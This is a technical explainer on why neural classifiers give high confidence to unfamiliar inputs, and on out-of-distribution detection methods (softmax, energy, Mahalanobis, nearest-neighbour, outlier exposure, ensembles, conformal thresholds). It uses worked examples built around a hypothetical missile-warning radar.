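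The proof applies to infinitely wide networks that predict a quantity rather than a label, and it depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that, even with the normalisation step, some weights fit the training data equally well but give unbounded outputs.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image classifiers, contain many normalisation steps, but connections that skip over a layer can carry unnormalised values past them. According to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), the bound on the output layer's input comes from the final normalisation, just before that layer. A transformer classifier with that step has bounded scores, so its confidence cannot tend to 1 in the way the theorem describes.

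A classifier with bounded scores can still come very close to full confidence. With two labels, a gap of only 10 between their scores gives a confidence of 0.99995. Bounded scores therefore rule out the limit in the theorem, but not the silent misclassification that would worry a warning centre.

### Fooling images

Several years before the theorem, researchers had found that networks could classify meaningless images with near-certainty, even when the pixel values were within the valid range. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated such images by a process modelled on evolution. Their program repeatedly altered a population of images at random, ran them through a trained network, and kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99 per cent within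 200 generations. The images looked like static or abstract strokes, and nothing like digits.

A network trained on ImageNet, 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was about 22 per cent, although images for 45 classes reached 99 per cent. Images built from regular patterns fooled the network more easily, with a median confidence of 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. Many of them contained a distinctive detail of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

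Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to how such networks divide the space of inputs. A classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes, so in a space with thousands of dimensions, the region it assigns to a class may be vastly larger than the part the training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from every boundary, can be classified with high confidence even if it resembles none of the examples. The satellite at 15 kilometres per second is a two-dimensional example. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that also estimated how probable an input was might be harder to fool, but the density results for house numbers in the previous section are a reason for caution.

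Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to recognise fooling images by adding them to its training data under their own label and then breeding new ones. This did not help with digits, even after 15 rounds. With ImageNet, the network's median confidence in the new images fell from 88 to 12 per cent, probably because patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

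Image classifiers have become much more accurate since these early networks. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on the 2012 network AlexNet, the later ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They also tried a much simpler search. For each image, it starts with a black image and tries 50,000 random changes, each to one colour value of one pixel, keeping only those that raise confidence in the target class.

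| Network | Median confidence in the target class | Share of classes fooled | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 89% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 96% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 100% | 3.6% |

The transformer was the easiest to fool, so a newer architecture gave no protection. Retraining on fooling images helped against some searches. ResNet-50's median confidence in evolved static fell from 80 per cent to under 3 per cent. But the pixel-by-pixel search, given three times as many attempts, still reached more than 99 per cent confidence on both ResNet-50 and the transformer. Networks trained on captioned images have a related weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) constructed single images that each score highly for many different captions.

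Somebody had to search for each of these images, usually with thousands of queries to the network. The images prove that there are regions where the network is nearly certain without justification, and an adversary who designs decoys might be able to exploit those regions. But the images are poor evidence of how a classifier would respond to the moon, or to any other object that nobody has optimised.

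### Unfamiliar inputs that nobody optimised

For that question, average confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images is more informative. Hein and colleagues measured it for their four normally trained networks.

| Training images | Familiar test images | Other image collections | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.46 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.72 |
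| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.61 |

Confidence falls by a useful amount on unfamiliar images, but not nearly enough. It should be about 0.10 when a network has no basis for choosing among ten labels, but the CIFAR-10 network averages 0.80 on house numbers. Its confidence is also higher on noise than on photographs of things it was never trained on, so stranger inputs do not reliably get lower confidence.

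Confidence on a single image can also be far above the average. The digit network's lowest average in the middle column, 0.49, is for grey photographs of animals and vehicles, but the *Supplement to "Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data"* shows one that the network labelled "2" with 99.6 per cent confidence. The highest average, 0.82, is for handwritten letters and is more excusable, because an "o" can look exactly like a zero.

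Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give equal confidence to every label on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell to the minimum of 0.10 on ordinary noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on images of house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images much more closely.

Kang and colleagues offer the main evidence on the other side. They trained networks on eight datasets and gave them inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as noisy photographs, sketches, and product reviews by different customers. The more the inputs differed, the closer the predictions came, on average, to a single fixed answer. For a classifier, that answer is roughly the share of each class in the training data, which is the best guess possible without seeing the input. The pattern held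 for image networks and a transformer that classified text.

Kang and colleagues argue that a trained network's weights respond strongly to a narrow set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal fades from layer to layer and the constants built into the network determine the output. This is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem, because that theorem concerns inputs whose magnitude grows without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory assumes the magnitude is capped.

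The tendency toward a fixed answer has exceptions. Digits altered to deceive a network moved its predictions away from that answer. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimated age, which predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. The experiments also mostly tested known classes with a changed appearance, where the correct label was still one of the options. An object of a new kind may contain exactly the patterns the weights respond to.

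Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, collected 5,879 photographs and checked by hand that none showed any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested a range of newer classifiers, including vision transformers, and set a confidence threshold for each so that it accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. Plain black, white and grey images fell below the threshold on the three networks whose results they highlight. On average, about half to four-fifths of the unfamiliar objects passed, depending on the network. Passing did not require near-certainty, and for one transformer the threshold was a confidence of only 38 per cent. Blank images caused less trouble than real objects resembling a known class, even though a blank image is about as far from the training data as an image can be.

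*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) argues that larger networks and datasets reduce overconfidence but do not remove its cause, because an ordinary network still has no way to measure its own uncertainty.

A classifier's decisions may not become more cautious even when its confidence drops as Kang and colleagues describe. In their tests, a standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the correct answer in training. Another network predicted the reward for each action, with a heavy penalty for wrong labels and none for abstaining. It abstained more often as the images became less like those in training.

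In a missile detector, the effect of the fixed answer would depend on the training examples its designers chose. If they used equal numbers of missiles, satellites and clutter, the probability of "missile" for a completely unfamiliar object would move towards one third, which is well short of certainty but enough to set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.05. If missiles made up one example in a thousand, the probability would move towards 0.001 and the alarm would not go off, whether the object was the moon or a new weapon.

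## How a system can flag an input as unfamiliar

A classifier can be nearly certain about an object it was never trained on, so designers who want an unknown flag have to add one. The usual approach is to compute an OOD score u(x), a single number that is higher for less familiar inputs, and to raise the flag when

u(x) > τ,

where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. (Many papers flip the sign, which changes nothing else.) Methods differ mainly in how they compute u. Engineers can add most of them to a finished classifier, while a few require changes to the training.

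### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score reuses the softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, flagged inputs whose largest softmax value was low:

u(x) = −max_k p_k(x).

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not treat a classifier's confidence as the probability that it was right, because their digit classifier averaged 91 per cent confidence on random noise. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so a detector can flag inputs with lower confidence as unfamiliar. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

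This score measures how undecided the classifier is among its own labels. It can catch an unfamiliar input that resembles several classes about equally, but it misses one that strongly resembles a single class. It also flags familiar inputs that are ambiguous. Li and colleagues found high uncertainty on ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, where more than one label is correct.

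Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses their overall level. They called it the energy:

u(x) = E(x) = −T · ln[exp(s_1/T) + … + exp(s_K/T)],

where s_1 to s_K are the class scores and T is a temperature, usually 1. If one label is well ahead, the energy is close to minus that label's score. Adding 5 to every class score lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number that their network had not been trained on. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, which are hard to tell apart, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The leading label had a score of about 11 for the photograph and only about 7 for the house number. Energy is therefore suited to inputs that give weak evidence for every label, even if one label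 is clearly ahead.

There is also a theoretical argument for energy, which *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sets out. Suppose the probability density of an input x together with label k is exp(s_k)/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Summing over the labels and taking logarithms gives

−ln p(x) = E(x) + ln Z.

Since Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy would be the same as ranking them by how rare they are. But ordinary training does not make the first assumption true, because it rewards the classifier for correct softmax values, which don't determine the overall level of the scores. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs by raising the score of the correct label.

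That tendency does not control the energy of inputs far from the data. In the invented radar rule, tripling the speed and climb angle of track B, the satellite, lowers its energy from −6.1 to −36.0. An object moving at 22.8 kilometres per second therefore scores as far more familiar than the satellite itself.

### Distances between internal features

Distance methods compare a new input with the training examples, using the features that a neural network passes to its last layer.

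Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the data normally vary:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features within each class k to get a class mean μ_k.
3. Subtract from each example the mean of its class, and use the differences to compute a covariance matrix Σ. This matrix describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. All classes share it.
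4. Compute a new input's features f(x) and find its distance to the nearest class mean:

u(x) = min_k (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k).

If the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared differences from the class mean, each measured in standard deviations. A speed difference of one kilometre per second adds much more to this sum if speeds within the class normally vary by 0.1 kilometres per second than if they vary by 10.

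The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve in many dimensions, with the same spread for every class. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that some ImageNet networks violate this assumption badly. The length of the feature vector varied far more than the assumption allows, and the distance largely depended on that length. Inputs with short feature vectors received small distances whether they were familiar or not. This is why the method can accept a plain black image, which contains little for the network to respond to and so produces small features. To correct this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance, so that only its direction affects the result.

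Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made no assumption about the shape of the classes. They also scale each feature vector to length one, but then store the vectors of all the training examples. The score is the distance from the new input's vector to the k-th closest stored one:

u(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖, where z = f(x) ÷ ‖f(x)‖.

For CIFAR-10, the detector used k = 50 nearest neighbours, so a single unusual training example close to an input cannot make that input look familiar. The disadvantage is that the detector must store and search a large set of examples.

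A newer method, described in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), needs less storage. It divides each class into clusters and records only the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. To score a new input, it counts how many features fall outside these ranges for each cluster of the predicted class and takes the lowest count.

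Scaling vectors to length one also has the disadvantage that any two vectors pointing in the same direction become identical, however different their lengths were. If a network's features for the tripled satellite were exactly three times those for the original, neither nearest neighbours nor Müller and Hein's version could distinguish the two. The constants in each layer usually prevent such exact scaling in a real network, but designers who expect very strong or very fast signals should check for it.

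### One track, two answers

An output score and a feature distance can conflict. For example, suppose the invented radar rule has a third feature, the duration of the echo. All the recorded objects were small and returned echoes of about 2.0 microseconds, so this feature does not help separate the labels, and the fitting procedure gives it a weight of zero. The three scoring formulas therefore stay the same.

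Suppose also that missiles in the training data average 6.4 kilometres per second, 26 degrees and 2.0 microseconds, and satellites average 7.6 kilometres per second, 1 degree and 2.0 microseconds. Within each class, the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 kilometres per second, 5 degrees and 0.1 microseconds.

Track D has a speed of 6.7, a climb angle of 24 degrees and an echo lasting 3.0 microseconds. An object much larger than a missile could produce an echo this long, because the object's far parts reflect the pulse later than its near parts.

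- Class scores: 7.5 for "missile", −0.4 for "satellite" and −1.7 for "clutter"
- Softmax confidence: 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−7.9) + exp(−9.2)] ≈ 0.9995
- Mahalanobis distance: (0.3 ÷ 0.5)² + (2 ÷ 5)² + (1.0 ÷ 0.1)² = 0.36 + 0.16 + 100 ≈ 100.5

If the features follow bell curves, only one missile in twenty would have a distance above 7.8 from the missile mean. The feature distance therefore clearly flags track D, while the softmax confidence gives no reason to question its classification. The table compares track D with track A, the ordinary missile, and track E, which is familiar but ambiguous.

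| Track | Speed (km/s) | Climb angle | Echo (μs) | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 25° | 2.1 | 0.9997 | −7.5 | 1.1 |
| D | 6.7 | 24° | 3.0 | 0.9995 | −7.5 | 100.5 |
| E | 7.0 | 5° | 2.0 | 0.50 | −4.7 | 2.1 |

Energy does no better than softmax on track D, because both depend only on the class scores, which the echo's duration doesn't affect. Track E, by contrast, has low confidence because it lies on the boundary between "missile" and "satellite", even though it is well within the normal range for satellites.

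Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, generalise this. They split a feature vector z into a part that lies along the weights w of the predicted label and a remainder:

z_∥ = (z·w ÷ ‖w‖²) w, and z_⊥ = z − z_∥.

The predicted label's score depends only on the first part. In the example, the echo's duration belongs entirely to the remainder. Yang and colleagues found that the remainders of familiar inputs in the same class tend to point in a similar direction, while those of unfamiliar inputs do not. Their method measures how closely a new input's remainder matches the usual direction for its predicted class. It then adds this measurement to the energy after putting both on a common scale, so a very abnormal value of either can trigger the flag.

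Shin and Kim (2026) show in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that softmax confidence can miss most small changes in a model's features. In a transformer with 768 features, a small change noticeably alters the confidence in only one direction out of 768, and that direction varies from input to input. They combine softmax with a nearest-neighbour distance computed on a part of the features that varies little in training. They aim to catch wrong labels in general, including those given to inputs from known classes whose appearance has changed.

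The distance could flag track D only because the echo's duration was one of the features. A network that learns its own features isn't trained to keep a measurement that doesn't help separate its labels. For the same reason, feature distance barely helped Li and colleagues pick out the dogs in their experiment.

### Density models and reconstruction

Another approach ignores the labels and models the inputs themselves. Engineers fit a model of the probability density p(x) to the training data and flag inputs where it is low:

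u(x) = −ln p(x).

The Mahalanobis method is a density model applied to features instead of raw inputs. A density score should catch inputs in regions where training data are rare. But the density depends on the chosen representation, and a different source can produce readings in the densest region, as in the earlier example of the faulty receiver.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation for the weakness of density scores. It proves that p(x) ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal classifier that separates the training data from uniform noise, which for images looks like television static. Telling photographs of animals from static is easy, but it gives little help in telling them from photographs of house numbers.

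A 2019 variant divides the input's density under the training distribution by its density under a second model, which engineers fit to deliberately corrupted training data. The ratio compares two possible sources of the input, and it does not depend on how the input is represented, because changing the representation scales both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The method works well only if the second model resembles the unfamiliar inputs the system receives. A more recent approach, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), compresses each input into a short list of numbers and tests statistically whether they fit the pattern expected of familiar inputs.

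Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an input and then rebuild it. The score is the error

u(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The network learns to rebuild the kinds of input it has seen, so a large error suggests something else. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a detector based on reconstruction in their 2016 paper, alongside the softmax score.

Reconstruction error can catch inputs that break the regularities the network used to compress the data, but it can miss extreme values of the features the network stores. In the radar example, suppose the compressed version stores only speed and climb angle, and the network always fills in an echo of 2.0 microseconds. Track D's echo of 3.0 microseconds gives an error of (3.0 − 2.0)² = 1, while track A's error is only 0.01, so a suitable threshold catches track D. The error is zero for the tripled satellite with an ordinary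 echo, because the network stores its impossible speed and reproduces it exactly.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

The methods so far use only familiar data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also showed the classifier a large collection of other inputs during training and taught it to be undecided about them. The training procedure minimises

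average of [−ln p_y(x)] + λ · average of [−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x′)].

The first average covers familiar inputs x with correct label y. The second covers the sample outliers x′ and is smallest when every label gets probability 1/K. If track D were an outlier in a three-label training set, its second term would be about 5.7. The minimum is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so training would lower the detector's confidence on it. For image classifiers, λ was 0.5. After training, the detector uses the softmax confidence as before.

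For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues drew the outliers from 80 million small images from the web, after removing any that were also in the CIFAR data. They also tried images distorted with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy. Their training penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another, which creates a gap between the two groups' energies. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) generates artificial outliers instead of collecting real ones.

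A more direct approach adds an extra label, "other", and trains the classifier to give it to the sample outliers. The score is the probability of that label. The classifier still has a fixed list of labels, but one of them now serves as an unknown flag. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who analyse a 2021 version, found that these methods have much in common. Let q be the probability that an input comes from the familiar data and not from the sample outliers. With unlimited data and perfect training, both the extra label and the energy version rank inputs by q. Outlier exposure gives label k the probability

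p_k = q · c_k + (1 − q)/K,

where c_k is the correct probability of that label if the input is familiar. For example, a three-label classifier would have a confidence of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.40 in an input that is certain to be a missile if it is familiar, but has only a 10 per cent chance of being familiar.

All these methods therefore depend on whether a new object looks more like the sample outliers than like the familiar data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. A large collection of odd echoes would help the radar flag the moon as unfamiliar if the collection included other large, distant objects, but the designers could not be sure of that in advance.

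### Disagreement between models

Many sets of weights can fit the training data equally well but give different answers on other inputs. Bayesian methods give each set a probability based on how well it fits the data and the designers' prior assumptions, then average the sets' predictions using those probabilities. Computing this average exactly is usually impractical for a large network. Deep ensembles, which date from 2017, approximate it by training several networks from different random starting weights.

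A single number for uncertainty would mix two things. One is the uncertainty within each model, which is high for an ambiguous track even if all the models agree that it is ambiguous. The other is disagreement between models. Researchers separate them using entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, which is zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely:

u(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

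Suppose every model in an ensemble gives "missile" and "satellite" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69, so their difference, u, is zero. Now suppose half of the models give "missile" 0.99 and the other half give "satellite" 0.99. The average prediction is still 0.5 for each label, but the entropy of each model's prediction is only 0.06, so u is about 0.64. The softmax confidence of the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

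Whether an ensemble would flag track D depends on how the networks were trained. Echo durations hardly varied in the training data, so the networks could end up with different leftover weights on that feature and disagree about a long echo. But many training procedures shrink weights that do not help, and then all the networks would ignore the duration and agree on "missile". More data of the same kind would also reduce the disagreement. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited familiar data the models would agree on everything, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist.

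### Setting the threshold and measuring the result

Designers can set the threshold τ without any unfamiliar examples. They compute scores for familiar inputs held out of training and choose a τ that accepts most of them, usually 95 per cent. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the equivalent step for nearest-neighbour distances, which is to sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position n × (1 − α), where α is the share of familiar inputs the designers are willing to flag wrongly.

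Suppose 20 familiar tracks have the following distances:

0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.1, 4.5, 5.0, 5.6, 6.3, 7.2, 9.8.

With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 19th score, 7.2, and the detector wrongly flags one familiar track, the one at 9.8. Suppose the designers then test the detector on five unfamiliar tracks, with distances 2.5, 6.0, 8.5, 30 and 100. It flags the last three and accepts the first two, so its miss rate at 95 percent acceptance is 40 percent.

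AUROC summarises performance without choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that it equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar tracks form 100 pairs. The unfamiliar track at 2.5 scores higher than 8 familiar ones, the track at 6.0 higher than 17, the track at 8.5 higher than 19, and the other two higher than all 20. The AUROC is therefore

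(8 + 17 + 19 + 20 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.84.

A tie would count as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so replacing every distance with its square root would change neither the AUROC nor the miss rate.

Even with an AUROC of 0.84, the detector in this example misses two of the five unfamiliar tracks at the usual threshold. AUROC and the miss rate at that threshold can also rank detectors differently, because AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the familiar tracks.

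Papers often call the miss rate FPR95 or FPR@95, short for false positive rate, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich use the name for the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. In this example, reaching 95 per cent means catching all five unfamiliar tracks. That requires a threshold just below 2.5, which flags 12 of the 20 familiar tracks, or 60 per cent.

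### What a conformal guarantee covers

Twenty tracks are too few to show that a threshold of 7.2 will accept 95 per cent of future familiar tracks. Conformal inference, a statistical approach that researchers developed in the early 2000s, gives a precise guarantee even for small samples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. The designers set aside n familiar inputs, the calibration set, which they do not use for training. A new input's p-value is

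p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with a score of at least u(x)) ÷ (n + 1),

and the detector flags the input if p(x) ≤ α.

A familiar input comes from the same source as the n calibration inputs, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks among the most unfamiliar 5 per cent is therefore at most 5 per cent, for any scoring method and any shape of distribution.

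If the 20 familiar tracks are the calibration set, track D has a p-value of 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.048, because no calibration score is as high as 100.5. The detector flags it at α = 0.05. The unfamiliar track at 8.5 has a p-value of 2 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.095 and is not flagged, although it was above the simple threshold of 7.2. With n calibration tracks, no p-value can be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a low α requires a large calibration set. If a radar checks 10,000 familiar tracks a day and is allowed an average of one wrong flag a day, α is 0.0001 and the calibration set needs at least 9,999 tracks.

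The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, so the rate of wrong flags with their actual set may be higher or lower. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, measured this variation with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each. The rates followed the theoretical distribution, which for α = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 20 calibration tracks and α = 0.05, the variation is much larger, and the theoretical chance that the true rate exceeds 10 per cent is 12 per cent.

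Designers can correct for this with a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a p-value threshold that keeps the rate of wrong flags below a target with a stated probability. For a 5 per cent target and a 90 per cent probability, 45 calibration tracks are enough if the detector flags only inputs that score higher than all of them.

All of this requires that familiar inputs keep coming from the same source. *ConfHit* (2026) states the condition as exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new input would not change their joint probability. If a radar is calibrated in summer, the condition may fail in winter, when the aurora is different, and the system may wrongly flag far more than 5 per cent of ordinary clutter.

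Even if the condition holds, the guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches. A detector that ignored the input and used a random number as its score would satisfy the guarantee at α = 0.05 but catch only about 5 per cent of unfamiliar objects. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) notes that the ability to catch them depends on the quality of the score. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests whether batches of data have shifted away from what a model for tables can handle. It also proves a limit on false alarms but leaves a full analysis of detection to future work. A conformal detector based on softmax confidence would have the same guarantee as one based on Mahalanobis distance, but it would accept track D as an ordinary missile.

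## How reliable the detection of unfamiliar inputs is

In published tests, out-of-distribution detectors set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs missed from about 1 per cent to almost 98 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A detector that scored inputs at random would miss 95 per cent. The miss rate depends partly on the network and the scoring method, but at least as much on which unfamiliar inputs are used in the test. Detectors are good at catching inputs that look nothing like the training data, but they often miss new objects that resemble a known class.

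### The argument against relying on a classifier

Li and colleagues argue that a better score cannot fix the usual detectors, because those detectors rely on a network that was never trained for the job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its own classes. A network that sorts cars from trucks has no reason to learn how either differs from a dog.
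2. A new kind of object may happen to share the features that the network did learn.
3. If its features match those of a familiar object, no distance between features can tell the two apart.
4. The network computes its class scores from the same features, so softmax confidence and energy cannot tell them apart either.

Inputs with identical features receive identical scores, but researchers disagree about how much information training discards and how often a new object shares the remaining features with familiar ones.

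In the earlier example, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, yet the Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from those classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on cars and trucks alone. Its confidence that dogs were trucks covered the same range as its confidence about real trucks. But a network can distinguish two or three classes using very few features, so these demonstrations are close to a worst case.

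The ImageNet results are harder to dismiss, because a network needs many features to separate 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (objects from classes outside the 1,000), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). Softmax confidence had an average miss rate of 66.5 per cent across all networks and collections. Three other output scores, including energy, averaged more than 60 per cent. The table gives the softmax miss rates for four of the networks.

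| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 48.0% |

The last network is a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. It does better than the others but still accepts about half of the unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in language. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96.3 per cent accurate on familiar sentence pairs. On pairs drawn from image captions, all four output scores had miss rates of 95 to 96 per cent, no better than chance. On a third dataset, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, the miss rates in the detailed results were 83 to 88 per cent. The caption result is less alarming than it sounds, because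 those pairs use the same three labels as the training data, and an unfamiliar input doesn't need to be flagged if the model can still classify it correctly.

### What the features contain

High miss rates show that the usual scores fail, but the features may still contain the information needed to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. To test this, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features and correct labels that no real detector could have. They ran the test on four ImageNet networks and measured the oracle's performance on images held out of its training.

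Even the oracle could not fully separate the groups on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot. Still, the test suggests that training had made some unfamiliar images very hard to recognise as unfamiliar.

The oracle also did much better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so the features held useful information that the distance didn't use. Li and colleagues traced much of this gap to irrelevant features. A distance adds up differences in every direction, and most directions don't help show whether an object is new. When they kept only the directions that worked best for a given collection of unfamiliar images, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required having the unfamiliar images.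 The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

So a designer who knew what new object to expect could build a much better detector for it. Without that knowledge, the designer has to weigh all the directions by some general rule, and will often do it badly.

### Attempts to fix the problem

Li and colleagues tested most of the standard remedies. Training on sample outliers improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests on CIFAR-10, though not the detection of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But teaching the network to be undecided about odd-looking inputs also made it worse at recognising familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Its accuracy on them fell by more than 10 per cent compared with ordinary training. A missile detector trained this way could have more trouble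 recognising a known missile seen through a worn receiver.

Adding an "other" label worked only when the new objects resembled the examples under that label, so the classifier in the earlier experiment caught bottles but missed hamsters.

More training data can make a Bayesian classifier worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted an approximate Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. As they added training examples of these classes, the plausible sets of weights became more alike, and the classifier got worse at detecting new kinds of objects, until it did about as well as a single ordinary classifier.

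Larger networks and broader training data improved detection, but slowly. Even with the largest transformer, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95. In a separate comparison of 54 networks, the largest improvement came from pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a bigger collection that contains the classes in ImageNet-OOD. This is a good way to improve a detector, but it works by training the network on the supposedly new objects, so they are no longer unfamiliar.

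The argument also applies to generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, even though they don't depend on class labels. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector models the familiar readings as a bell curve centred on μ and flags readings that have low density under this model.

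- With μ = 0, the model is exactly right, and the AUROC works out at about 0.86.
- With μ far below zero, the model is badly wrong, but the AUROC rises to about 0.92.

The wrong model detects the unfamiliar readings better because it scores every higher reading as less familiar, and the unfamiliar readings happen to be higher. If they had been centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would have been about 0.08. A model that describes the familiar data well may therefore still detect unfamiliar data poorly, and the best detector depends on where the unfamiliar data lie.

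The same thing happened with real images. As Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the fit of the bell curves that the Mahalanobis method uses to model ImageNet features, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, and it could often rebuild noisy pictures of textures it had never been trained on.

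### Where detection works

Combining stronger networks with better scores gives much better results. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million weights and broad pretraining. The table shows the lowest miss rate among the 21 scores on each of six existing collections.

| Unfamiliar images | Number of images | Lowest miss rate |
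|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% |

The simple confidence thresholds described earlier missed about half to four-fifths of the unfamiliar objects in NINCO, a set of hand-checked photographs. A miss rate of 17 per cent is a large improvement, and it suggests that classifiers have some use in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

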